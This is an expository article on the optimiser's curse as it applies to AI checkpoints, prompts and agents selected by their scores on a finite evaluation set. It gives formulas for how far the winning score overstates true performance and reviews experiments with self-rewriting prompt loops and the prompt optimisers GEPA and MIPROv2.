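# The optimiser's curse in choosing AI policies on a finite evaluation set

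## Choosing an AI policy by its score on a finite set of test items

The optimiser's curse is the tendency of the option that looks best to turn out worse than its estimate. It arises when people estimate each option's value with some error and choose the one with the highest estimate, because luck has usually raised that estimate. Capen, Clapp and Campbell described the effect in 1971 for competitive bidding, where it is called the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, list genetics and clinical trials among the fields where the effect is well known, and find that people who evaluate language models have mostly overlooked it.

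AI developers run into the curse because they produce many versions of a system, score each one on the same limited set of test items, and keep the top scorer. The versions may be models, prompts, agent programs, decision rules or checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training). "Policy" is the general word for whatever the developer is choosing and would deploy.

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints and 500 test items, and a checkpoint either passes an item or fails it. The developer runs every checkpoint on every item and keeps the one with the most passes, which passed 365 items, or 73%. What pass rate should the developer expect from it on new items of the same kind?

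The numbers are invented, but the situation is common. SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of software engineering tasks, also has 500 pass/fail items, and Xu and colleagues found 173 models ranked on it. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes saving several checkpoints and deploying the one that scores highest, though the checkpoints are scored on the hardest training samples rather than on a separate test. Prompt optimisers and agents that edit their own instructions work in much the same way. Hu and Tang call the shared step "keep-if-better" in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026).

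The 20 checkpoints are the candidates, the 500 items used to choose between them are the selection set, and the 73% is the winning score. A candidate's true value is its expected score over the whole distribution from which the 500 items came. The developer cares about true values but can see only scores.

### The choice as a stochastic program

Operations researchers have studied this predicament for decades under the heading of stochastic programming, which means optimising an expected value when some of the inputs are random. Let $\xi$ be an item drawn at random, and let $Y_j(\xi)$ equal 1 if candidate $j$ passes it and 0 if it fails. The problem the developer would like to solve is

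$$\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,20\}} v_j, \qquad v_j = \mathbb{E}[Y_j(\xi)],$$

where $v_j$ is the true value of candidate $j$. Nobody can compute that expectation without running the candidate on every item it might ever meet. So the developer solves a substitute, with an average over the 500 items $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_{500}$ in place of the expectation:

$$\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,20\}} \hat v_j, \qquad \hat v_j = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} Y_j(\xi_i).$$

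Sample-average approximation (SAA) replaces an expected objective with its average over a sample, then optimises that average. According to Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan (2013), in *Monte Carlo Sampling-Based Methods for Stochastic Optimization*, the idea was also called "sample-path optimization" and "stochastic counterpart" before the present term took hold. They point out that SAA is not an algorithm, since it specifies which problem to solve but not how to solve it. Solving the problem can take most of the effort when the decision is continuous, but choosing among 20 checkpoints only requires sorting 20 numbers. Kleywegt and Shapiro analyse this finite case in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization* and prove that the optimal sample average converges to the true optimum as the sample grows.

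Most of this literature is about minimising cost rather than maximising a score, so an optimistic estimate there is one that is too low. The textbook modeller also usually knows the distribution of the random inputs and can simulate as many more draws as computing time allows, whereas an AI developer has to write, buy or collect each additional test item.

### Why the winning score runs high

Write $b$ for the candidate with the highest true value and $w$ for the winner, the candidate with the highest score. They may or may not be the same checkpoint. On any selection set whatever, $\hat v_w \ge \hat v_b$, because otherwise $w$ would not have won. Now average over all the sets of 500 items that the developer might have drawn. Which candidate is truly best does not depend on the draw, so its average score is just its true value: $\mathbb{E}[\hat v_b] = v_b$. And whichever candidate wins, its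 true value cannot exceed that of the best one, so $v_b \ge v_w$. Putting these together gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat v_w] \;\ge\; v_b \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[v_w].$$

On average, the winning score is at least as high as the best candidate's true value, which is at least as high as the true value of the candidate the developer keeps. The average winning score is strictly higher than the best candidate's true value if any other candidate has a chance of outscoring the best one.

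Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, prove the left-hand inequality in two lines for the minimising case, and Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive it from Jensen's inequality. The chain also appears in decision analysis, where Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, makes essentially the same argument for a decision-maker comparing noisy value estimates. Philpott (2022), in *Distributionally robust sample average approximation*, shows both inequalities on one slide, titled "Post decision disappointment".

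Mak and colleagues attribute the bias to "inside information". The original problem is to find a decision that does well over everything that might happen, while the sampled problem only requires one that does well on the cases in the sample. An optimiser with access to those cases will fit its decision to them. In the checkpoint example, the fitting is only the selection, from 20 checkpoints, of one that happened to suit these 500 items.

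The theorem requires that each candidate's score be unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated draws of items, and that the candidates be fixed before any of them is scored. A developer who writes new prompts in response to the scores violates the second condition. The objective does not have to be smooth or convex, so the theorem applies to a list of unrelated prompts as well as to a continuous range of settings.

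The first condition is easy to take for granted in AI testing, because the developer can run every checkpoint on every item, but it often fails in other fields. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study cases where nobody can observe what a new policy would have achieved, so analysts fill in the missing outcomes with a predictive model. They simulated the placement of refugees in cities, using data constructed so that no placement policy could beat random assignment, and the standard method still reported employment gains of around 60%. Using separate data to choose and evaluate a policy corrects the error in the checkpoint example, but it does not reliably correct this one, because the model's predictions are biased.

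The inequalities hold on average, but they can fail in a single sample. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan give the example of a seller who must decide how much stock to buy before knowing the demand. The seller's best achievable expected profit is 1.07. In one simulated run of demand data, the optimised sample average was 1.11 with 10 observations, 0.84 with 30, 0.98 with 90 and 1.06 with 270. Only the first of these exceeds 1.07. Similarly, a developer's winning checkpoint can do better on fresh items without contradicting the inequalities.

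### The two parts of the overstatement

The overstatement is the winning score minus the winner's true value. Adding and subtracting $v_b$ splits it in two:

$$\hat v_w - v_w \;=\; (\hat v_w - v_b) \;+\; (v_b - v_w).$$

The right-hand bracket is the optimality gap, the true value that the developer gave up by not choosing the best candidate, and it is never negative. The left-hand bracket is the amount by which the winning score exceeds the best candidate's true value. It can be negative on a given draw but not on average. Suppose the winning checkpoint scores 73% but has a true value of 70%, and the best of the 20 candidates has a true value of 71%. The score overstates the winner's true value by three points. One point is the optimality gap, a real loss that a better choice would have avoided. The other two are only an error in the score, since no candidate has a true value above 71%.

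*Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) also distinguishes optimism about the optimal value from optimism about the chosen solution. It relates the latter to overfitting in machine learning, where the optimised sample average corresponds to the training loss and the true performance to the test loss.

The name "optimizer's curse" comes from Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*. It concerns decision analysis, where a consultant estimates the value of each course of action and recommends the highest. The paper built on Harrison and March's 1984 article *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises*, which looked at the difference between what a decision-maker expects and what then happens. Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimates are independent, unbiased and normally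 distributed, with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is therefore the largest of three draws from a standard normal distribution, which averages 0.85. On average, the decision-maker expects 0.85 and gets zero. With any three equally good options and noise of this kind, the overstatement averages 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates. With more options it grows, at a diminishing rate.

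Each of the three estimates in this example is unbiased, so someone who chose an option in advance and looked only at its estimate would be right on average. The bias comes from picking the option with the highest estimate, which is why, as Xu and colleagues note, it can't be detected from the standard error of a single model's score. Even if a developer audits all 20 checkpoint scores and finds each one sound, the winning score can still be too high.

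The decision-maker has not chosen badly, though. The three options are equally good, so the optimality gap is zero and the whole 0.85 is error in the estimate. When the options differ, the average gap is above zero. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction* to the article gives revised figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. At a spacing of one standard deviation, picking the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time, and the average overstatement is 0.54. The original article gave 0.22 for that case, which they attribute to an error in their simulation. To rounding, 0.22 is the average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the best option's true value. The remaining 0.32 of the overstatement is the average optimality gap.

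Andrew Gelman (2026), in the post *The optimizer's curse*, likewise argues that the problem lies in the over-optimistic estimate, not in the decision. If the developer has no prior grounds for preferring one checkpoint to another and has scored them all on the same items, there is good reason to keep picking the top scorer, because a sensible correction pulls every score towards a common average without changing their order. Hu and Tang derive a formula of this type for rewritten prompts, in which the candidate with the highest measured gain also has the highest corrected gain. That corrected gain may still be negative, in which case the developer should keep the old prompt.

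### Lower than reported, worse than another candidate, worse than the start

When a selected system scores lower on fresh test items, people tend to say that the search "overfitted". This can mean at least three things: the system scores lower than reported, it is worse than another candidate the developer passed over, or it is worse than what the developer had before the search began. The search was a mistake only if the third is true.

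Suppose the developer in the checkpoint example had previously been using a checkpoint with a true value of 68%, which scored 69% on the selection set. The winner, reported at 73%, scores 70% on new items. That is one point below the best candidate but two points above the checkpoint it replaces, so the developer was right to switch. The reported gain was four points, an overstatement of two. This is smaller than the three-point error in the winner's score because the old checkpoint's score was also one point too high. Hu and Tang use "inflation" only for the error in a score and "overstatement" only for the error in a gain.

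Their experiments include both an overstated gain and an apparent gain that was really a small loss. They ran GEPA, a program that improves prompts by studying failures and rewriting the instructions, with only 16 validation items. On a question-classification task, the prompt improved by 38.8 points on the validation items but by 19.2 points on 600 held-out items that had played no part in the search. The validation score badly overstated the gain, though the gain was still large. On grade-school mathematics, where the model already got 95% right, the validation score showed a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was 0.9 points worse than the original. GEPA uses earlier scores to write new candidates, so these figures reflect more than a single choice from a fixed list. The validation set was also very small.

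Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, formally define these distinctions for hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that a developer fixes before training. They define meta-overfitting as the gap between validation error and true error, and test regret as how much worse the selected configuration is than the best one tried. They reserve "overtuning" for cases where the search had already settled on a better configuration and then moved away from it, and they show that a validation score can be wrong without overtuning.

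A reanalysis of several large collections of tuning runs excluded the roughly 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved on the starting point, because its measure of overtuning divides by that improvement. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, and in about 10% the final choice was worse than the default or first configuration. The 10% figure varies a good deal between collections, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a disappointing fresh score usually means a wasted search.

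The complaints also require different measurements. To find out whether the winning score was too high, the developer only has to run the winner on fresh items. Finding out whether the search was worth doing also requires running the starting policy on the same fresh items. The optimality gap takes the most testing to measure, because any of the other 19 checkpoints might actually be the best.

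## Estimating how far the winning score overstates performance

Before running any new tests, a developer can estimate the average overstatement from the number of items, a rough pass rate, the number of candidates and some measure of how often the candidates' results agree. The estimate is simplest when all the candidates are equally good, because any difference between their scores is then luck.

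### A formula for equally good candidates

Suppose $K$ candidates all have the true pass rate $p$, and the developer runs each of them on the same $n$ items. The result on one item is a pass or a fail, with variance $p(1-p)$, so the score of any single candidate has a standard error of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With a true pass rate of 70% and 500 items, the standard error is 2.05 percentage points. The developer has to guess the true rate, but the guess hardly matters because the standard error at 73% would be 1.99 points.

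The candidates share some of their luck. If the 500 items happen to be easy, every checkpoint will score well on them. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two candidates' scores, and assume that it is the same for every pair and not negative. With a few hundred items the errors are close to normally distributed, and the error in candidate $j$'s score splits into a shared part and a part of its own:

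$$\hat v_j - p = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,E_j\right),$$

where $W$ and $E_1, \dots, E_K$ are independent standard normal variables. The shared part, $W$, moves all the scores up or down together and has no influence on which candidate wins. The winner is the candidate with the largest $E_j$. Since $W$ averages zero, only the average of the largest $E_j$ remains. Write $m_K$ for the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normals. Then

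$$\text{average overstatement} \approx \sigma \, m_K \sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

For 20 candidates, $m_K$ is 1.87. If the checkpoints' results were independent, the winning score would be too high by 2.05 × 1.87, or about 3.8 points, on average. If the results had a correlation of 0.8, this average error would be multiplied by the square root of 0.2, reducing it to about 1.7 points.

Checkpoints from one training run tend to pass and fail the same items, so it is more realistic to assume a high correlation than none. A developer can measure the correlation by counting the items on which checkpoints disagree. If two equally good candidates get different results on a share $d$ of the items, the formula becomes $m_K\sqrt{d/2n}$. At a pass rate of 70%, a correlation of 0.8 means that two checkpoints disagree on about 42 of the 500 items, compared with about 210 if they were independent.

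| Candidates | $m_K$ | Overstatement, independent (points) | Overstatement, correlation 0.8 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 5.6 | 2.5 |

The table assumes 500 items and a true pass rate of 70%. Going from 2 candidates to 20 more than triples the overstatement, but going from 20 to 200 increases it by less than half. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) gives an upper bound that grows with the square root of $\log K$. For independent candidates, this amounts to replacing $m_K$ with $\sqrt{2\log K}$, which is 2.45 for 20 candidates, about 30% above $m_K$.

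The number of items has a stronger effect, and quadrupling it halves the overstatement. With 20 checkpoints and a correlation of 0.8, the winning score is about 3.4 points too high on 125 items, 1.7 on 500 and 0.9 on 2,000. The number of lucky passes still grows, but more slowly than the number of items, so the percentage falls. With 20 independent checkpoints, the leader has about 10 lucky passes after 125 items and 19 after 500. De la Pena and colleagues prove the general version, in which the first quarter of the items produces about half of the final number of lucky passes.

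The overstatement on a single item set can be far from these averages. With a correlation of 0.8, it averages 1.7 points but has a standard deviation of about 1.9, nearly all of it from luck that the policies share. On almost one set in five, the winner's score would understate its performance. An overstatement of three points, as in the earlier example, would not be unusual.

### Shared items and separate items

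Correlation between scores helps because only the differences between them decide the winner. Shapiro (2003), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming*, notes that when two decisions are evaluated on the same sample, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the scores' variances minus twice the scores' covariance. This can be much smaller than the variance with independent samples.

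In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) measured the effect on one small language model in eight configurations, which differed in prompting and output randomness. They treated 4,000 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro as the whole population, so they knew each configuration's true value. They then repeatedly drew small test sets from these questions. The winning score exceeded the best true value by an average of 3.1 points when all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, and by 18.9 points when each answered its own 8 questions.

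That comparison holds the number of questions fixed but not the number of runs. The shared design gave each configuration eight times as many questions, which by itself would cut the excess by a factor of about 2.8 if the configurations were equally good. The rest of the sixfold difference comes from correlation and from the configurations' unequal true values. A normal model with the measured variances and correlations predicted an excess of 3.05 points for the shared design, almost exactly the observed value.

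### When some candidates really are better

Candidate policies rarely all perform equally well. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction covers their three evenly spaced options at a range of spacings, measured in standard deviations of the noise in one estimate.

| Spacing | Chance of picking the best | Overstatement as printed in 2006 | Corrected overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
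| 0.4 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 66% | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The overstatement falls much more slowly than the 2006 figures suggested. The difference between the last two columns, again the average optimality gap, rises from zero to 0.33 at a spacing of 0.8 and then falls to 0.16 at a spacing of 2. The gap is largest at intermediate spacings because picking the wrong option loses little when the options are almost equal and seldom happens when they are far apart.

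In the checkpoint example with a correlation of 0.8, only the noise specific to each score matters, and it has a standard deviation of 0.92 points. Three checkpoints spaced 0.4 points apart would therefore have nearly the same overstatement as three equal ones. If they were 1.8 points apart, the overstatement would be only 0.2 points.

If the noise stays the same, true differences between candidates cannot raise the average overstatement above its value for equal candidates, because the error in the winner's score is one of the $K$ errors and cannot exceed the largest of them. The formula therefore gives an upper bound if the developer has estimated the noise and counted the candidates correctly.

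The spread of the scores indicates how far below the ceiling the overstatement is likely to be. Hu and Tang treat the candidates' true values as random draws too, and derive an average overstatement of $(1-h^2)\,s\,m_K$ for a selection set that no earlier round has used. Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from true differences. If the 20 checkpoint scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, noise with a standard deviation of 0.92 points accounts for 37% of their variance, and the overstatement averages about 1.0 points instead of 1.7. If the scores spread no more widely than noise alone would cause, $h^2$ is zero and the two formulas agree.

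### What happens as the test set grows

The working formula has a counterpart in the theory of sample-average approximation. Let $S^*$ be the set of candidates that tie for the highest true value. Kleywegt and Shapiro prove, here turned round for maximisation, that as $n$ grows

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat v_w - v_b) \;\Rightarrow\; \max_{j \in S^*} G_j,$$

where the arrow means convergence in distribution. The $G_j$ are normal variables with mean zero and the same variances and covariances as the candidates' results on one item. Candidates outside $S^*$ drop out, because with enough items they no longer win.

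If several candidates tie for best, the maximum on the right has a positive mean, so the average excess of the winning score over the best true value shrinks at the rate of one over the square root of the number of items, as Shapiro notes. When all $K$ candidates tie and every pair has the same correlation, this is the working formula.

When one candidate is strictly best, the right-hand side is a single normal variable with mean zero, and the excess shrinks faster than one over the square root of $n$. For a finite list of candidates scored on pass/fail items, it shrinks exponentially. An excess can arise only when a worse candidate outscores the best one, and Kleywegt and Shapiro show that the probability of this happening falls exponentially under a mild condition that pass/fail items always satisfy.

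If two checkpoints disagree on 8.4% of items but are equally good overall, the winning score exceeds their true score by an average of 0.52 points on 500 items and 0.16 on 5,000. If one is truly a point better, the winning score exceeds that checkpoint's true score by an average of 0.16 points on 500 items and about 0.001 on 5,000.

However, the distinction between a tie and a unique optimum can mislead at realistic sample sizes. On 500 items, the checkpoint that is one point worse wins 22% of the time. Linderoth, Shapiro and Wright (2002), in *The Empirical Behavior of Sampling Methods for Stochastic Programming*, expect problems with many nearly optimal solutions to behave like problems with many tied ones at any finite sample size, so the bias may be large and slow to disappear. A developer comparing adjacent checkpoints should probably plan for the bias to shrink at the slow rate.

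Whatever the rate, adding items never makes the average excess worse. Mak and colleagues prove this with a short averaging argument. Take $n+1$ items and leave out each one in turn, which gives $n+1$ smaller sets of $n$ items. Let $\hat v_j^{(-i)}$ be candidate $j$'s score when item $i$ is left out. A candidate's score on the full set is the average of its scores on the smaller sets, so

$$\max_j \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \hat v_j^{(-i)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \max_j \hat v_j^{(-i)}.$$

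The left side uses the same candidate for all the smaller sets, while the right side can use a different winner for each, so the right side is at least as large. Each smaller set has the same distribution as a fresh draw of $n$ items, so taking expectations of both sides shows that the expected winning score on $n+1$ items is no higher than on $n$.

The theorem compares the winning score with the best candidate's true value, and it gives no such guarantee for the optimality gap. Suppose candidate A scores zero on every item, while candidate B loses one point on 90% of items and gains eight on the rest. B is worse by 0.1 points per item on average. B wins 10% of the time on a single item but 57% of the time on eight, because one gain outweighs seven losses. The developer's average loss from choosing B is therefore higher with eight items than with one, though it approaches zero as the number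 of items grows.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that every candidate has the same standard error. This is reasonable when all of them run on the same items and have similar pass rates. In the nine pools of candidates that Viakhirev and colleagues examined, the largest item variance was at most 1.81 times the smallest. The assumption fails if the developer tests some candidates on fewer items to save money. A checkpoint that has run on only 50 items has a standard error of 6.5 points, and is much more likely to reach the top by luck than one that has run on 500.

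Viakhirev and colleagues prove a limit on the overstatement that does not assume normal or equal noise. If the scores are independent, the overstatement cannot exceed $\sqrt{(K-1)/2K}$ times the square root of the summed variances. For 20 independent checkpoints this limit is 6.3 points, while the normal formula gives 3.8. If the scores may be correlated, but never negatively, the limit rises to 8.7 points. These limits are safe but very loose, because they also cover patterns of noise unlike any in the nine pools.

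The normal approximation also becomes inaccurate for small test sets and high pass rates. A policy with a true pass rate of 97% can score at most three points too high, but a normal curve has no such limit. Viakhirev and colleagues tested three pools in which every candidate was more than 95% accurate, giving each candidate its own eight items. The normal model predicted an excess of nearly 8 points over the best true value, but the actual excess was between 2.1 and 2.4 points. Across all their experiments, the typical ratio of actual to predicted excess rose from 0.60 with a budget of 16 items to 0.96 with 1,024.

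Scores that measure money, time or the severity of harm can err in the other direction, because a rare item may outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. An example from Kleywegt and Shapiro can be restated with three policies. The first always scores zero. The second gains 1 on almost every item but loses 2,000 on about one item in a thousand. The third loses 2 on almost every item but gains 1,000 on those same rare items. The second and third each lose about 1 per item on average, so the first is the best. But the first can never win on a set of 500 items, because the second scores highest if the set contains no rare item and the third scores highest if it contains one. The standard error computed from a set without rare items would be zero.

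Clustered items reduce the amount of information in the test set. The formula treats 500 items as 500 separate draws, but results on five questions about one document, or five bugs in one codebase, may be correlated. If the set has 100 groups of five, and the difference between two candidates' results has a correlation of 0.5 within a group, the variance is three times as large, and the 500 items provide as much information as about 167 independent ones. The overstatement for 20 checkpoints then rises from 1.7 points to 3.0. Computing the standard error from group totals accounts for the clustering.

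The developer may also have the wrong $K$. If the developer picked the 20 checkpoints from 200 by scoring them on the same items, $K$ is 200, and the overstatement rises from 1.7 points to as much as 2.5. $K$ also includes quick trials that nobody recorded. Because $m_K$ grows slowly, a rough count is good enough when the candidates were fixed in advance. If the developer wrote later candidates in response to earlier scores, the formula is wrong for any value of $K$.

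Keeping only apparent improvements adds a bias that $K$ does not capture. Hu and Tang consider a single new candidate that is truly worse than the current policy by an amount $e$. The measured difference is right on average, with noise of standard deviation $e$. If the developer keeps the candidate only when it appears better, the measured gain of a kept candidate is too high by about $1.53e$ on average. With $e$ equal to one point, a candidate that is one point worse passes the test 16% of the time, and when it passes, it appears on average to be about half a point better.

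### Randomness from one run to the next

The noise discussed so far comes from the choice of items. Many models also produce different outputs when they run on the same item twice, so a checkpoint may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. If each checkpoint runs once per item, the formula already includes this randomness, because it contributes to the variance $p(1-p)$ and to the disagreements between candidates. Adding a separate term for it would count it twice.

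It matters when deciding whether to repeat runs or add items. Let $a$ be the variance per item of a candidate's own luck with the items, and $b$ the variance per item from one run to the next. With $R$ runs per item, averaged, the overstatement for equally good candidates becomes

$$m_K\sqrt{\frac{a + b/R}{n}}.$$

Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are equal in the example with 20 checkpoints and a correlation of 0.8. Running every item four times reduces the overstatement from 1.7 points to about 1.35, and more repeats cannot bring it below 1.2. Running each of 2,000 different items once takes the same number of runs but reduces the overstatement to 0.9, so new items are the better choice if the developer can get them.

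Run-to-run randomness can produce a winner even when the candidates are identical. Under the same assumptions, if the developer ran one checkpoint 20 times on the 500 items and reported the best run, the score would be about 1.2 points too high. Viakhirev and colleagues did not capture this effect in their experiments because they recorded each configuration's results once and then resampled only the questions.

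Rerunning the winner on the same 500 items would reveal some of the overstatement. In the example with equal variances, its score would fall by about 0.85 points on average, because the luck of the first run would not repeat. The other 0.85 points would remain, because those particular items happen to favour the winner, and removing that part of the overstatement requires new items.

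## What fresh tests show about selected prompts, agents and models

Anyone who scores a chosen policy again on new items can compare the drop in its score with the drop the theory predicts. Hu and Tang did this for 336 runs in which a language model rewrote the instructions for itself or for a smaller model. They pre-registered the study, writing down the design and hypotheses before the first run. There is less evidence about whole models and agents, and some of it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

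### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Each run starts from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model receives the current instruction and four inputs it got wrong, and writes four new versions. The loop scores all four on the selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. It uses the same selection items in every round, as most such systems do. Hu and Tang then compared the final instruction's score on the selection set with its accuracy on 600 held-out items.

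The main runs used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics). The failures shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. Each figure below is an average over eight runs, in percentage points.

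| Model and task | Score too high by, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Going from 16 items to 64 roughly halved the average error, from 16.7 to 7.7 points, consistent with the square-root rule. Going from 64 to 256 cut it to 2.6 points, a larger drop than the halving the rule implies, as one would expect if some rewrites really are better.

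Some of the error is present before any selection, because a small set may happen to be easy for the starting instruction. On TREC with the 7B model, a strict acceptance rule replaced an instruction only once in eight runs with 16 items, yet the final score was still 8.6 points too high on average. Hu and Tang subtract the starting instruction's error and estimate that the remaining error in later rounds averaged 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

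On TREC, the larger sets produced better instructions as well as less inflated scores. The 1.5B model gained 10.5 points more with 256 items than with 16, and the 7B model gained 6.4 points more. On Banking77, set size made no difference to the result because the loop found almost nothing worth keeping at any size.

Most of the rewrites these loops propose are bad, so a lucky score can easily lead them to accept a bad one. In separate runs where every rewrite was also tested on held-out items, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. Later rewrites lowered held-out scores on average in every setting, and only 4% to 39% of them, depending on the model and task, improved on the instruction they would replace.

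### How well the noise model fits, before and after reuse

The simple form of the theory covers one choice on items that no earlier choice has used, and only the first round of these loops meets that condition. For each replacement in that round, Hu and Tang computed how much the measured gain should exceed the held-out gain. They used earlier pilot runs to estimate the typical quality of rewrites, and the loop's item-by-item results to estimate the noise.

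| Selection items | Replacements in round one | Predicted overstatement of the gain | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 64 | 27 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 24 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

About a third of the predicted 9.0 points comes from the loop keeping only apparent improvements. Without that filter, the prediction for the best rewrite would be 6.0.

The match at 16 items is partly luck. On Banking77, the model predicted 7.0 points and the loops showed 12.9. For the 1.5B model on TREC, the prediction was 5.9 points and the loops showed 1.9. Each case had four to six replacements. Hu and Tang also did this analysis after seeing the runs. They interpret the result as agreement on average, not calibration, which seems right. A developer could use the model to judge whether to expect an error of one point or ten, but not to correct a particular score.

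In later rounds the fresh-items model no longer fits, because it predicts too large an overstatement. With 16 items, the measured gain from replacing an already selected instruction was too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the model's 9.7. With 64 items, it was too high by 1.9 points, compared with the model's 3.7.

A likely reason is that rewrites now have to beat the current instruction's lucky score. Suppose an instruction with a true value of 60% scores 70% on the selection set because those items suit it. A rewrite with a true value of 65% that also scores 65% is rejected, even though it is better. In effect, a rewrite must score more than ten points above the current instruction's true value to replace it. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, though they did not isolate it as the cause, and its strength depends on how much of the luck carries over to the rewrites. Each later replacement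 adds less error, but the total keeps rising over the rounds.

Drawing new selection items in each round prevents this build-up, but it did not help in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. On TREC with 64 items, the loops with new items made 33 replacements across three runs, compared with 16 for the loops that reused items, and had a smaller held-out gain (14.4 points against 21.3). When most proposals are harmful, each new set gives another opportunity for a bad rewrite to score well by chance. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, and the loops with new items also produced fewer valid rewrites per round.

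### Two prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang made the same measurements on GEPA and on a second published prompt optimiser, MIPROv2. GEPA keeps adding revised prompts to a pool, while MIPROv2 writes all its prompts at the start (16 in these tests) and then searches among them. A Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters did the tasks, and a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts. The gains below are averages over five runs that started from a one-sentence prompt. The GEPA figures are for a budget of 2,250 scored answers.

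| Optimiser and task | Validation items | Reported gain | Held-out gain | Overstatement of the gain | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 | 26.5 | 14.1 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 | −1.9 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 18.8 | 12.6 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
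| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

The reported gain is the rise in the score that the optimiser uses to choose among candidates. GEPA's developers report results on separate test sets, so these figures cast no doubt on their published gains.

The prediction uses the formula for a single choice, counting each prompt in the pool as a candidate. It is reasonably accurate for MIPROv2, which fixes its list of prompts before scoring any of them. The largest error is on TREC with 16 items, where several prompts often tied for first place, which a model based on the normal distribution doesn't allow for. For GEPA with 16 items, the actual overstatement was 1.5 to 1.9 times the prediction. GEPA generates new prompts from those that scored well on the validation items, so its 91 prompts are not independent, and counting them as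 if they were understates how closely the search has fitted those items.

More validation items made GEPA's reported score far more accurate but did not lead to better prompts, whereas they doubled MIPROv2's held-out gain on TREC. This is probably because the two optimisers use their budgets differently. Within 2,250 scored answers, GEPA could revise prompts about 107 times with 16 validation items but at most 10 times with 256, and the extra revisions made up for noisier choices between prompts. A developer who pays for each scored answer may therefore do well to search on a small set, as long as nobody treats the resulting score as a measure of performance.

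Reported gains were most misleading when the search started with a good prompt. When GEPA started from its own best earlier prompt and used 16 validation items, the reported gain was 25.0 points on both tasks, but the held-out gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. When a Qwen3.5 model in the self-rewriting loop started from a competent instruction, the reported gain on TREC was 14.8 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

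Held-out accuracy also fell in the MIPROv2 runs on Banking77 with 16 items, and in the 1.5B model's loops on the same task, where the selection-set score had risen by 12.5 points. All three losses are smaller than two standard errors, so they are better evidence that the reported gains didn't carry over to new items than that the search reduced accuracy. An earlier, exploratory set of three runs had shown a loss of 5.4 points on Banking77, which shrank to 0.6 points with eight new runs.

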